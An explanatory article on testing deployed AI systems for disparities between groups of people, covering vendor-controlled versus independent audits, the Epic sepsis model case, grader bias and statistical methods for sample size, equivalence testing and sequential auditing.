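# Auditing deployed AI systems for disparities between groups, and the limits of vendor-controlled tests

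## Who runs the test and under what conditions

An inference audit systematically tests the outputs of a deployed AI system and compares them across groups of people. In machine learning, "inference" means running a trained model on new cases. The auditor examines outputs such as which applicants a hiring tool recommends or what a chatbot tells a worried patient. Details of how engineers built the system may explain a result, but neither those details nor the maker's description can replace test results. The term "inference audit" is not established. Researchers more often write of bias audits or algorithmic audits, which can also include reviews of training data and company procedure.

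A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more traits, such as race, sex, dialect, language, schooling or income. A disparity is a difference between subgroups in how often the system errs, how often it gives the favourable outcome (the selection rate), or how good its answers are.

Averages easily hide disparities because a small group has little weight in them. Suppose a bank's telephone assistant takes questions from 10,000 callers, 500 of whom have a strong regional accent.

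| Callers | Number | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accent | 9,500 | 9,025 | 95% |
| Regional accent | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All callers | 10,000 | 9,325 | 93% |

The overall figure is each group's rate weighted by its share of callers: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325. A 35-point gap in a group that makes up 5 per cent of callers lowers the average by less than two points. Even if the assistant gave all 500 people in that group a wrong answer, the bank could still truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy. An auditor who reports each group separately, with enough people in each to rule out chance, will see the gap.

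### The auditor and the setting

A first-party audit is one that a developer runs on its own system. A third-party audit is run by someone independent of both the developer and the customer. Papers differ on how to classify an auditor whom the developer pays. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organize outside audits, defines a second-party audit as one done by a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, or by someone the counterparty hires. It adds that some people would use "third-party" for an audit by a consultant the audited company hires, although the payment may disqualify such an audit as external oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third party" for organizations with no contractual tie to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties if the audited organization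 has not hired them, whereas *Outsider Oversight* notes that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing.

An auditor whose client can go elsewhere has a financial reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work.

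NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, points out that a company testing its own system has access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation is currently the more mature practice. But it concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because a company may go easier on itself than an outsider would. It says audits should check, among other things, whether the system performs as its maker claims and whether it suits the setting in which people will use it.

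Those are different questions, and independence helps mainly with one of them. A test also has to resemble real use. Field conditions are those of the system at work, with its actual users, their wording, the channels they come through, the settings the customer chose and the length of time they keep at it. Vendor-controlled conditions are those in which the maker or seller chooses the data, the groups, the measure, the settings, the access or what the public gets to read. Control and realism vary separately, which gives four kinds of test:

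| | Prepared data | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor controls the test | A developer scores its model on records it has collected | A developer analyses the logs of its live product |
| Outsider controls the test | Researchers run the system on photographs or questions they have assembled | Researchers compare the live system's outputs with what happened to the people concerned |

An independent laboratory test can miss behavior by real users that its questions don't cover. A developer who studies its own logs sees real use, but decides alone what to count. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) proposes two other dimensions, the auditor's relation to the developing team and level of access. Access is separate from realism. An auditor with the full source code might run it only on prepared data, while a hospital that cannot see inside a model can still observe how it works on patients.

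Realistic test conditions matter because the cases a system handles in use can differ from those it was built or tested on, a difference called distribution shift. A model fitted to patients who are mostly not very ill may do worse on a cancer ward, even though the model itself has not changed.

### Where a vendor's control can shape a result

A vendor can influence the outcome of a test at seven points without falsifying anything.

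- Data. The vendor picks the cases, and may pick ones that look like those on which it trained the system.
- Groups. A test that records sex but not dialect cannot reveal a dialect gap, and a category called "other" can bury several small groups.
- Measure. A system can rank people well and still raise mostly false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that auditors should define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the company's selection.
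- Level of aggregation. Good results at one site can cancel bad ones at another once someone pools them.
- Settings. The threshold, the score above which a system raises an alarm or recommends a person, trades missed cases against false ones.
- Access. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats.
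- Publication. Companies often keep internal evaluations private. Some of those who commented to NTIA defended this, arguing that forced disclosure would make the evaluations less thorough.

### The Epic sepsis alert

The history of one hospital product illustrates most of these points. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company whose software holds patients' records, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, put Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41 per cent in 2025. The model adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen or twenty minutes. The hospital sets the threshold for an alert. Epic suggested between five and eight, and the University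 of Michigan's hospital chose six.

Epic summarized the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases that the model catches against the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

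In 2021 researchers at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent). It raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalized patients, and only 12 per cent of those alerts were correct.

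These researchers worked at a hospital that was an Epic customer, so on a strict definition their study was not a third-party audit. Working there also gave them access to the live system's scores, which were already in the hospital's records.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from a disagreement about what sepsis is and when it starts. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases by billing codes, which departments and hospitals assign in different ways. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US public health and Medicare authorities, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's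 analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

Timing matters because the model takes antibiotic orders as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the score can rise in response, and a test that counts this later score gives the model credit for what the doctor already suspected. Statisticians call this problem label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its size in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan by changing only when they stopped counting scores.

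| Scores counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same model at the same hospital can therefore look excellent, mediocre or useless depending on a choice that the headline figure doesn't show. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so the bottom row is the best measure of early warning. Some of the fall in AUC occurs because records hold less information early in a stay. To separate this effect from that of clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored those orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than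 that of Epic's model.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the threshold was low and suited to a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net. It also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before deployment. The choice of threshold affects the number of alerts but not the AUC, which covers every threshold, and a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67 per cent. Epic also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a fairer measure of an alert's worth than the total caught, although those 183 patients must be weighed against almost 7,000 alerts.

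The researchers also complained that performance documents were confidential and that no peer reviewer had seen them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that customers' administrators could read the full formula and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. This access let hospitals check the claim but excluded patients and unaffiliated academics.

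### Later evidence on the same product

The Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely across nine hospitals in one network, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Patel and colleagues list the study's AUCs as ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Distribution shift could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick people.

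Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70 that does not overlap with Epic's range. Two other Epic models, for readmission and end-of-life care, also performed worse than the company reported. But the index that predicts patient deterioration scored 0.79 against Epic's 0.80, so not all of the company's figures were inflated. Patel and colleagues list several possible causes for the gaps, including models fitted too closely to their development data, differences between patient populations, and change over time.

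The sepsis figure covers 922,754 patients but comes from only three studies, two of them from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods. It also omits an outside study by Cull and others that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and reached 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That result suggests that the vendor's control of the test doesn't explain the whole gap, since outsiders using a code-based definition got a similar number.

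By then the 2021 findings described an old product, because Epic had replaced the model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic had also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the health system. More than 100 organizations were still running the original version in August 2025, so the 2021 findings still have some practical relevance.

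The new figures also need careful reading. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37, and between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at those settings did not have sepsis. The test was independent, but the vendor's advice still affected which cases it counted. Epic advises users to disregard scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

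The definition of sepsis in this study depends partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. When the model is in use, an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates did not change after the switch. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided it by running the new version on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts system with the scores hidden from clinicians. Under three accepted definitions of sepsis, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The middle value, for the definition used to train the model, is slightly above Epic's own range. They suggest that local training may explain the match, since the hospital system had fitted the model to about 250,000 of its earlier encounters and so removed much of the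 shift in advance.

Epic cited the four-system study in its reply to the meta-analysis. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a company spokesperson as saying that the pooled studies mostly concerned first-generation models, and that the advice to validate locally matched Epic's guidance. The evidence on the sepsis model supports this.

A tool that scores lower than its vendor reported may still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a children's model at two emergency departments, using definitions that accounted for the threshold and timing of alerts in practice. The model performed worse than the vendor had reported. Yet after the hospitals introduced the alert, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. They received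 antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, though that result was borderline, and the fall in deaths from 6 to 4 per cent could have been chance. Because the study compared one period with a later one, other changes in care may account for part of the improvement.

The sepsis case shows an overstated average and wide variation between hospitals. It does not in itself show a demographic disparity, because the headline 2021 figures compare a vendor's number with a hospital's. Researchers who compared groups of patients using the new version found little disparity. Wong and colleagues saw no marked difference by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what would be expected from the groups' different rates of sepsis, and the two health systems with the largest shares of Black patients had the highest AUCs. In Massachusetts, under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and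 0.88 for white patients, and 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. Both comparisons use the AUC, which does not show whether a single alert threshold misses more cases in one group than in another.

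## How to test a running system for group disparities

An independent auditor makes the same choices about data, groups and settings that let a vendor shape a result. Someone who picks the measure after seeing the outputs can find a disparity, or find none, in almost any system. A careful auditor therefore writes the plan before testing the system and publishes it with the results.

### What to measure and what to record

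An auditor starts by identifying how the system could harm a person, because the harm determines what to measure. If the harm is that a hiring tool passes people over, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates, which US guidance expresses as a ratio. If the tool overlooks qualified people, the auditor compares true positive rates, the share of qualified applicants the tool recommends. If a system casts suspicion on innocent people, the auditor compares false positive rates, the share of innocent people it flags. For a chatbot, the measure may be the share of answers that are adequate by a written standard.

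A system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a model on a standard dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000, and constrained it to select men and women at similar rates. The selection rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but among people who earned more than $50,000, the share the model identified differed by 32 points between men and women.

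COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their likelihood of reoffending, caused a well-known dispute over how to measure disparities. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that, by a different measure, a high-risk rating was no less reliable for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès (2024) confirmed this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, finding with 90 per cent confidence that the share of high-risk ratings that proved right was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

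The auditor then records the model version, the date, the settings, the channel and the state of the account, including any memory of earlier chats. Companies often update models without announcing it, so even a named model is "a moving target", as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) puts it.

The channel matters because researchers tend to use an application programming interface (API), through which a program sends questions straight to the model, while most other people use an app or website, where the company adds hidden instructions, tools and memory. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts by both routes to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed with each other more often. For ChatGPT,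 the difference was about as large as that between two successive versions of the model. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions nor changing the API's settings reliably closed the gap.

Their method is a useful template. They opened new accounts on the same subscription tier, sent everything from one network, switched off memory and tools, and started a fresh chat for every question. They submitted each prompt through both the app and the API within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to occur in between. Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so they told the model in the prompt not to use it. They still could not confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model.

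A model can score the same claim higher or lower in its web app than through its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports tests in which models rated a pseudo-scientific claim. One version of Grok consistently gave it 75 through the API but close to zero on the web, while some other models rated it higher on the web.

If the app lowers every group's accuracy by 3.4 points, the gap between groups stays the same. But the app may affect one group more than another, and an API test alone can't rule that out. At least part of an audit should therefore run through the channel that customers use. For a telephone assistant, this means testing with recorded speech, since typed questions skip the speech recognition, which may be less accurate for some accents. Switching off memory also makes a test less realistic. The results are easier to repeat, but they describe an account that few regular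 customers have.

### Groups and prompts

Logs seldom record a user's race, dialect or schooling, so the auditor has to get group labels from another source. Users' own reports are usually the best evidence of identity, but people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. Recruiting speakers of a dialect gives the auditor more control over group sizes, but it overrepresents people who are easy to recruit.

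Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited most of their participants through an online panel, whose members may be better at using a chatbot than other people in their communities. They aimed for about 40 people in each group but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) aged 55 or over. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of AAVE, so the effects of race and dialect cannot be separated in that comparison.

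Auditors use names in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may put a name into a prompt to see how it affects the system's output. This involves no labeling error, although a name can suggest age and class as well as race. Or they may use a real user's name, address or writing to guess the person's group, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

Wrong guesses about group membership usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the system answers 90 per cent of one group's questions adequately and 85 per cent of another's, and that one in five people under each label belongs to the other group. The labeled groups then score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85 = 89 per cent and 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 = 86 per cent. The measured gap is three points instead of five, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many answers. This calculation assumes that the system treats mislabeled people like other members of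 their true group. If it reacts to the same cue that misled the auditor, the measured gap can be either smaller or larger than the true one.

Prompts can be matched or natural. Matched prompts make the same request and differ only in the trait under test. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), for example, models answered the same multiple-choice questions written in standard American English and in six other varieties. Because nothing else changes, the wording must have caused any consistent difference in the answers. But the test doesn't measure how large the gap is in practice, because members of the group may seldom write that way or ask those questions.

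Natural prompts, taken from logs or written by recruits, can show the size of the gap in practice if they represent the people the system serves. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an unrepresentative set can exaggerate or understate the gap, and proposes that auditors with access to different populations pool their summary statistics. Natural prompts are weaker evidence of what causes the gap. If one group asks harder questions about tax, for example, it may get worse answers even though the system ignores how its members write.

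To tell whether wording or content causes a gap, an auditor can collect natural questions from both groups and rewrite each in the other group's style. The cause is wording if the gap follows the style, and content if it follows the questions. Speakers from each group need to check the rewrites, which can also go out of date. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) points out that people writing in a second language increasingly use AI to revise their text, so a test made of unedited learner errors resembles their real messages less and less.

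### Repeats and grading

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model on the same test can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two different models. Auditors can correct for this by asking each question several times and using its average score.

Asking each question several times makes an average score more precise, but only up to a limit (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). The score's variance comes partly from the auditor's choice of questions and partly from the randomness of each answer. Asking every question K times divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and questions spread evenly from very hard to very easy, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by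 half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, new questions are a better use of the budget.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier answers. The auditor would then be testing a system that behaves differently from the one in use.

Graders should not know which group each answer belongs to. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, scored identical student writing differently when the attached profile suggested a different race, class or schooling.

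Hiding the label may not be enough, because a chatbot often replies in the user's own language or style. If the grader is a language model, its biases then affect the audit's results. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models took 1.35 and 0.90 points off essays with non-native phrasing, despite identical content and instructions not to penalize style. The models showed little such bias in mathematics and programming, which suggests that a marking scheme based on checkable facts is safer than a general impression of quality. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that AI graders were better at judging European languages than African ones, and that they preferred the answer in the more widely used language when comparing two. The human raters in the Japanese study also marked down second-language writing.

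A biased grader can make an audit show a disparity where none exists. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are adequate in both groups, but the grader wrongly fails one in twenty of the adequate answers given to one group. That group's score falls to 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent. To catch this, the auditor can give the grader the same answer written in each group's style, and have people regrade a random sample from every group. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 grading decisions and found 98.7 per cent agreement, but an audit of disparities needs the agreement rate for each group.

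### Long conversations

Some failures appear only after many turns of conversation. Auditors can script these turns so that every group sends the same messages, which keeps the comparison controlled. But the script can't adapt to the chatbot's replies, so its later messages may stop making sense. Many researchers instead use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and can react to those replies.

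Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, giving all their details at the start and seldom objecting when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which draws on about 1,000 real dialogues, likewise warns that simulated users don't create the difficulties real users do and can make results too optimistic.

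Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users and 39 per cent with people. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

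The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than others, which is more serious for an audit of disparities. Its predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. This shows that a generic simulator can hide a disparity, but not how well a simulator would do if told to write in AAVE, because the researchers compared every group with the same generic simulated user.

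Simulated users are therefore better for finding possible failures than for measuring how common those failures are. Recruited people give a better estimate, but in both studies they were acting out assigned tasks, with no money or order of their own at stake. Conversations with actual customers come closest to ordinary use, but they require consent, and the auditor can't control what people ask.

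### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of one group's questions adequately, and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 85 per cent in another group. To decide how many questions to test, the auditor conventionally accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and aims for an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting the five-point gap if it exists.

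An estimated gap counts as significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a standard error being the typical size of the sampling error. For 80 per cent of estimates to clear that bar, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. A yes-or-no score with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance of the estimated gap is (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)/n, with n answers per group. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

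n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² = 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 683

Miller's general version of this formula also covers matched questions. Scores on matched prompts tend to rise and fall together, since a hard question is hard in any dialect, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are compared. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the combined variance drops from 0.2175 to about 0.110, and 347 matched pairs are enough.

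Testing more groups raises the sample size needed per group. Twelve independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.42 per cent for each and raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.865 standard errors. The required sample becomes (2.865 + 0.842)² × 87 ≈ 1,196 per group, where 0.842 is the value for 80 per cent power and 87 is the sum of the two groups' variances (0.2175) divided by the squared difference between their rates (0.0025).

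Answers from one conversation are also less informative than the same number of answers from separate conversations, because a chatbot that misunderstands the user at the start will probably keep giving bad answers. If each conversation contributes m turns and their scores have correlation r, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect. With ten turns and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

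| Design | Answers needed per group | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, independent answers | 683 | 683 |
| Twelve comparisons, independent answers | 1,196 | 1,196 |
| One comparison, ten turns per conversation | about 2,530 | 253 |
| Twelve comparisons, ten turns per conversation | about 4,430 | 443 |

Ten turns therefore provide about as much information as 2.7 independent answers. The auditor needs fewer conversations but has to grade far more text. The auditor should check the assumed correlation of 0.3 in a small pilot, but it is plausible. Miller measured the effect on a mathematics test that contains each question in ten languages, and found a true standard error 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05. An auditor who ignores such grouping will greatly overstate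 the certainty of the results.

If a group is too small to supply 683 answers, a large comparison group partly makes up for the shortage. When there are 19 majority answers for each minority answer, as among the bank callers described earlier, about 416 minority answers are enough for a single comparison.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to find one. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language the software could not identify and 4 of 46 harmless items in English. The gap of eight percentage points was not significant, but with so few items, the test could reliably detect only a gap of at least roughly 36 to 41 points. The plausible range for the smaller group's error rate was 5 to 45 per cent.

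The comparison between countries in *Lost in Simulation* has the same weakness. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With about 40 people per group and four tasks each, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 16 points or larger, even if each person's four results were independent. The observed gaps between American speakers of Standard English and participants in the other countries were three to six points.

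Auditors should state the smallest gap the test could have found. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, reports this gap for each trait and flags groups that are too small to test. Its description states that an underpowered estimate is not evidence that there is no disparity.

To show that two groups receive nearly equal service, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin, say five points in either direction, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that the gap is zero. To run the equivalence test, the auditor calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90 per cent because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5 per cent, one for each end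 of that range.

The table shows both tests applied to the same observed result, in which 90 per cent of answers were adequate in one group and 88 per cent in the other.

| Answers per group | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3.1 to 7.1 | No | No |
| 683 | −0.8 to 4.8 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 1.0 to 3.0 | Yes | Yes |

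The audit can't reach a conclusion with 200 answers, but with 5,000 it establishes that there is a gap and that the gap is below the margin. A difference can therefore be statistically significant without being important. The margin is a judgment about how much harm people should tolerate. The auditor has to set it before seeing the data, or they could widen it until the system passes.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) also use a margin but start by assuming that the system is within it. Their test for certifying a violation reports one only if the data show that the gap exceeds the margin, which suits a regulator who may impose a penalty. Their screening test for early warnings is more sensitive but produces more false alarms.

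A test's starting assumption determines who has to produce evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this assumption to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on the other party. If the law presumes that a system is fair, a vendor benefits from a small sample because it rarely reveals a significant gap. In an equivalence test, a small sample works against the vendor, who needs enough data to support a claim of equal treatment.

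### Many groups at once

Bonferroni's correction is simple, but it requires more evidence than necessary when groups overlap. Results for women and for Black women, for example, tend to move together, and the correction ignores this. Cherian and Candès use the data to estimate how the groups' results move together. They define a group's disparity as its average score minus a target, such as the average for everyone, and calculate a margin of error in four steps.

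1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, putting each case back after drawing it, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity and note how far it has moved from the original estimate, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Keep only the largest of these scaled movements.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95 per cent of the largest movements stay below.

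The auditor converts that value back to each group's own scale and subtracts it from the group's estimated disparity to get a lower bound. Because the value comes from the largest movement in any group, the bounds hold for all groups at once with about 95 per cent probability. Without the scaling, noisy estimates for tiny groups would set a huge margin for every group. With it, a group's margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, as in an ordinary confidence interval.

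Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group, which means showing that its disparity is acceptably small, from flagging it as harmed. Certification works like an equivalence test applied to many groups. They regard a false certificate as the worse error, so they limit the chance of issuing even one. For flags, they limit the expected share that are false. They do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the groups by strength of evidence and applies a strict threshold to the strongest result and gradually looser ones to the rest. In records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, they examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average, limiting the expected share of false flags to 10 per cent.

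The guarantees hold for large samples. In one simulation with a nominal error rate of 10 per cent, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17 per cent of trials with 400 cases and 9.5 per cent of trials with 1,600. With little data, the method can also fail to certify groups that qualify. In another simulation, with 100 cases, it certified only about one in seven of them.

### Stopping early and choosing the next question

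Every query costs money, and many services limit how many a user can send. Sequential methods let an auditor check the results after each answer and stop once they are significant, because these methods account for repeated checks. With an ordinary test, an auditor who keeps checking will eventually find a significant difference even if the system treats the groups the same.

After each query, Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap within it. If a gap above the tolerance fits 16 times better, the audit reports a violation. If it fits only about a fifth as well, the audit reports compliance. Otherwise the audit continues, up to 4,000 queries. With a tolerance of five points, the audit used an average of 191 queries when the selection-rate gap was 17 points and 2,349 when it was 9 points. When the true positive rates differed by 7.5 points,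 16 of 20 audits ended without a verdict, although a test that used all the available data got the right answer every time.

The number of queries needed depended on the type of access. When the auditor could see the model's underlying scores as well as its decisions, the 9-point case took only 708 queries, but the test then measured a gap in scores rather than decisions. Access to scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries needed to test true positive rates. These models predicted income from tables of personal data, and the stopping rules do not provide an exact guarantee about error rates.

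An auditor may also want to follow up on suspicious answers by asking more questions of the kind the system seems to get wrong. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) limit the risk of a false alarm in such a search by treating it as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each answer, bets that the system will do badly on a chosen type of case. The payoffs are set so that the auditor cannot expect to make money if every sizable group meets the required standard. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, whatever the auditor asks and whenever the auditor stops.

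An auditor can test whether a system meets a required standard of 90 per cent correct by betting that the true figure is 70 per cent. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. If the system just meets the standard, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.78 = 1. Four wrong answers among the first nine turn one unit into 23, which is enough for the auditor to report a failure.

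In simulations by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, an auditor who already knew where a system was weak could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 observations. They also used the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall but only 58 per cent in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

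A failed audit is strong evidence of a weakness, but a pass depends on how well the auditor searched. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a weakness. The method tests whether any sizable group falls below a standard, not whether two groups receive unequal service, so a system that serves one group at 99 per cent and another at 91 would pass a 90 per cent standard.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the size of a disparity with few queries. The auditor trains two stand-in models that both agree with the system's answers so far, one with the largest disparity those answers allow and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the system on the cases where the two models disagree most. On a hate-speech detector into which the researchers had built a severe bias, this method measured the gap in AUC to within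 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. The saving was smaller on a commercial model that classified biographies, with 340 queries compared with 1,748. The method requires a large pool of cases whose groups and correct answers are already known.

Correct answers can be the hardest part of an audit to obtain, especially in medicine, where experts may take ten minutes to classify one hospital record. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small set of expert-classified cases with a large set that no expert has examined. Within each group, they use the small set to learn how the true outcome relates to the model's score and other patient information. They then predict the outcome for the remaining cases and calculate the model's error rates from those predictions. In an audit of a model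 that identifies depression from health records, this cut the variance of the error-rate estimates by up to 64 per cent, a reduction that would otherwise require nearly three times as many expert classifications.

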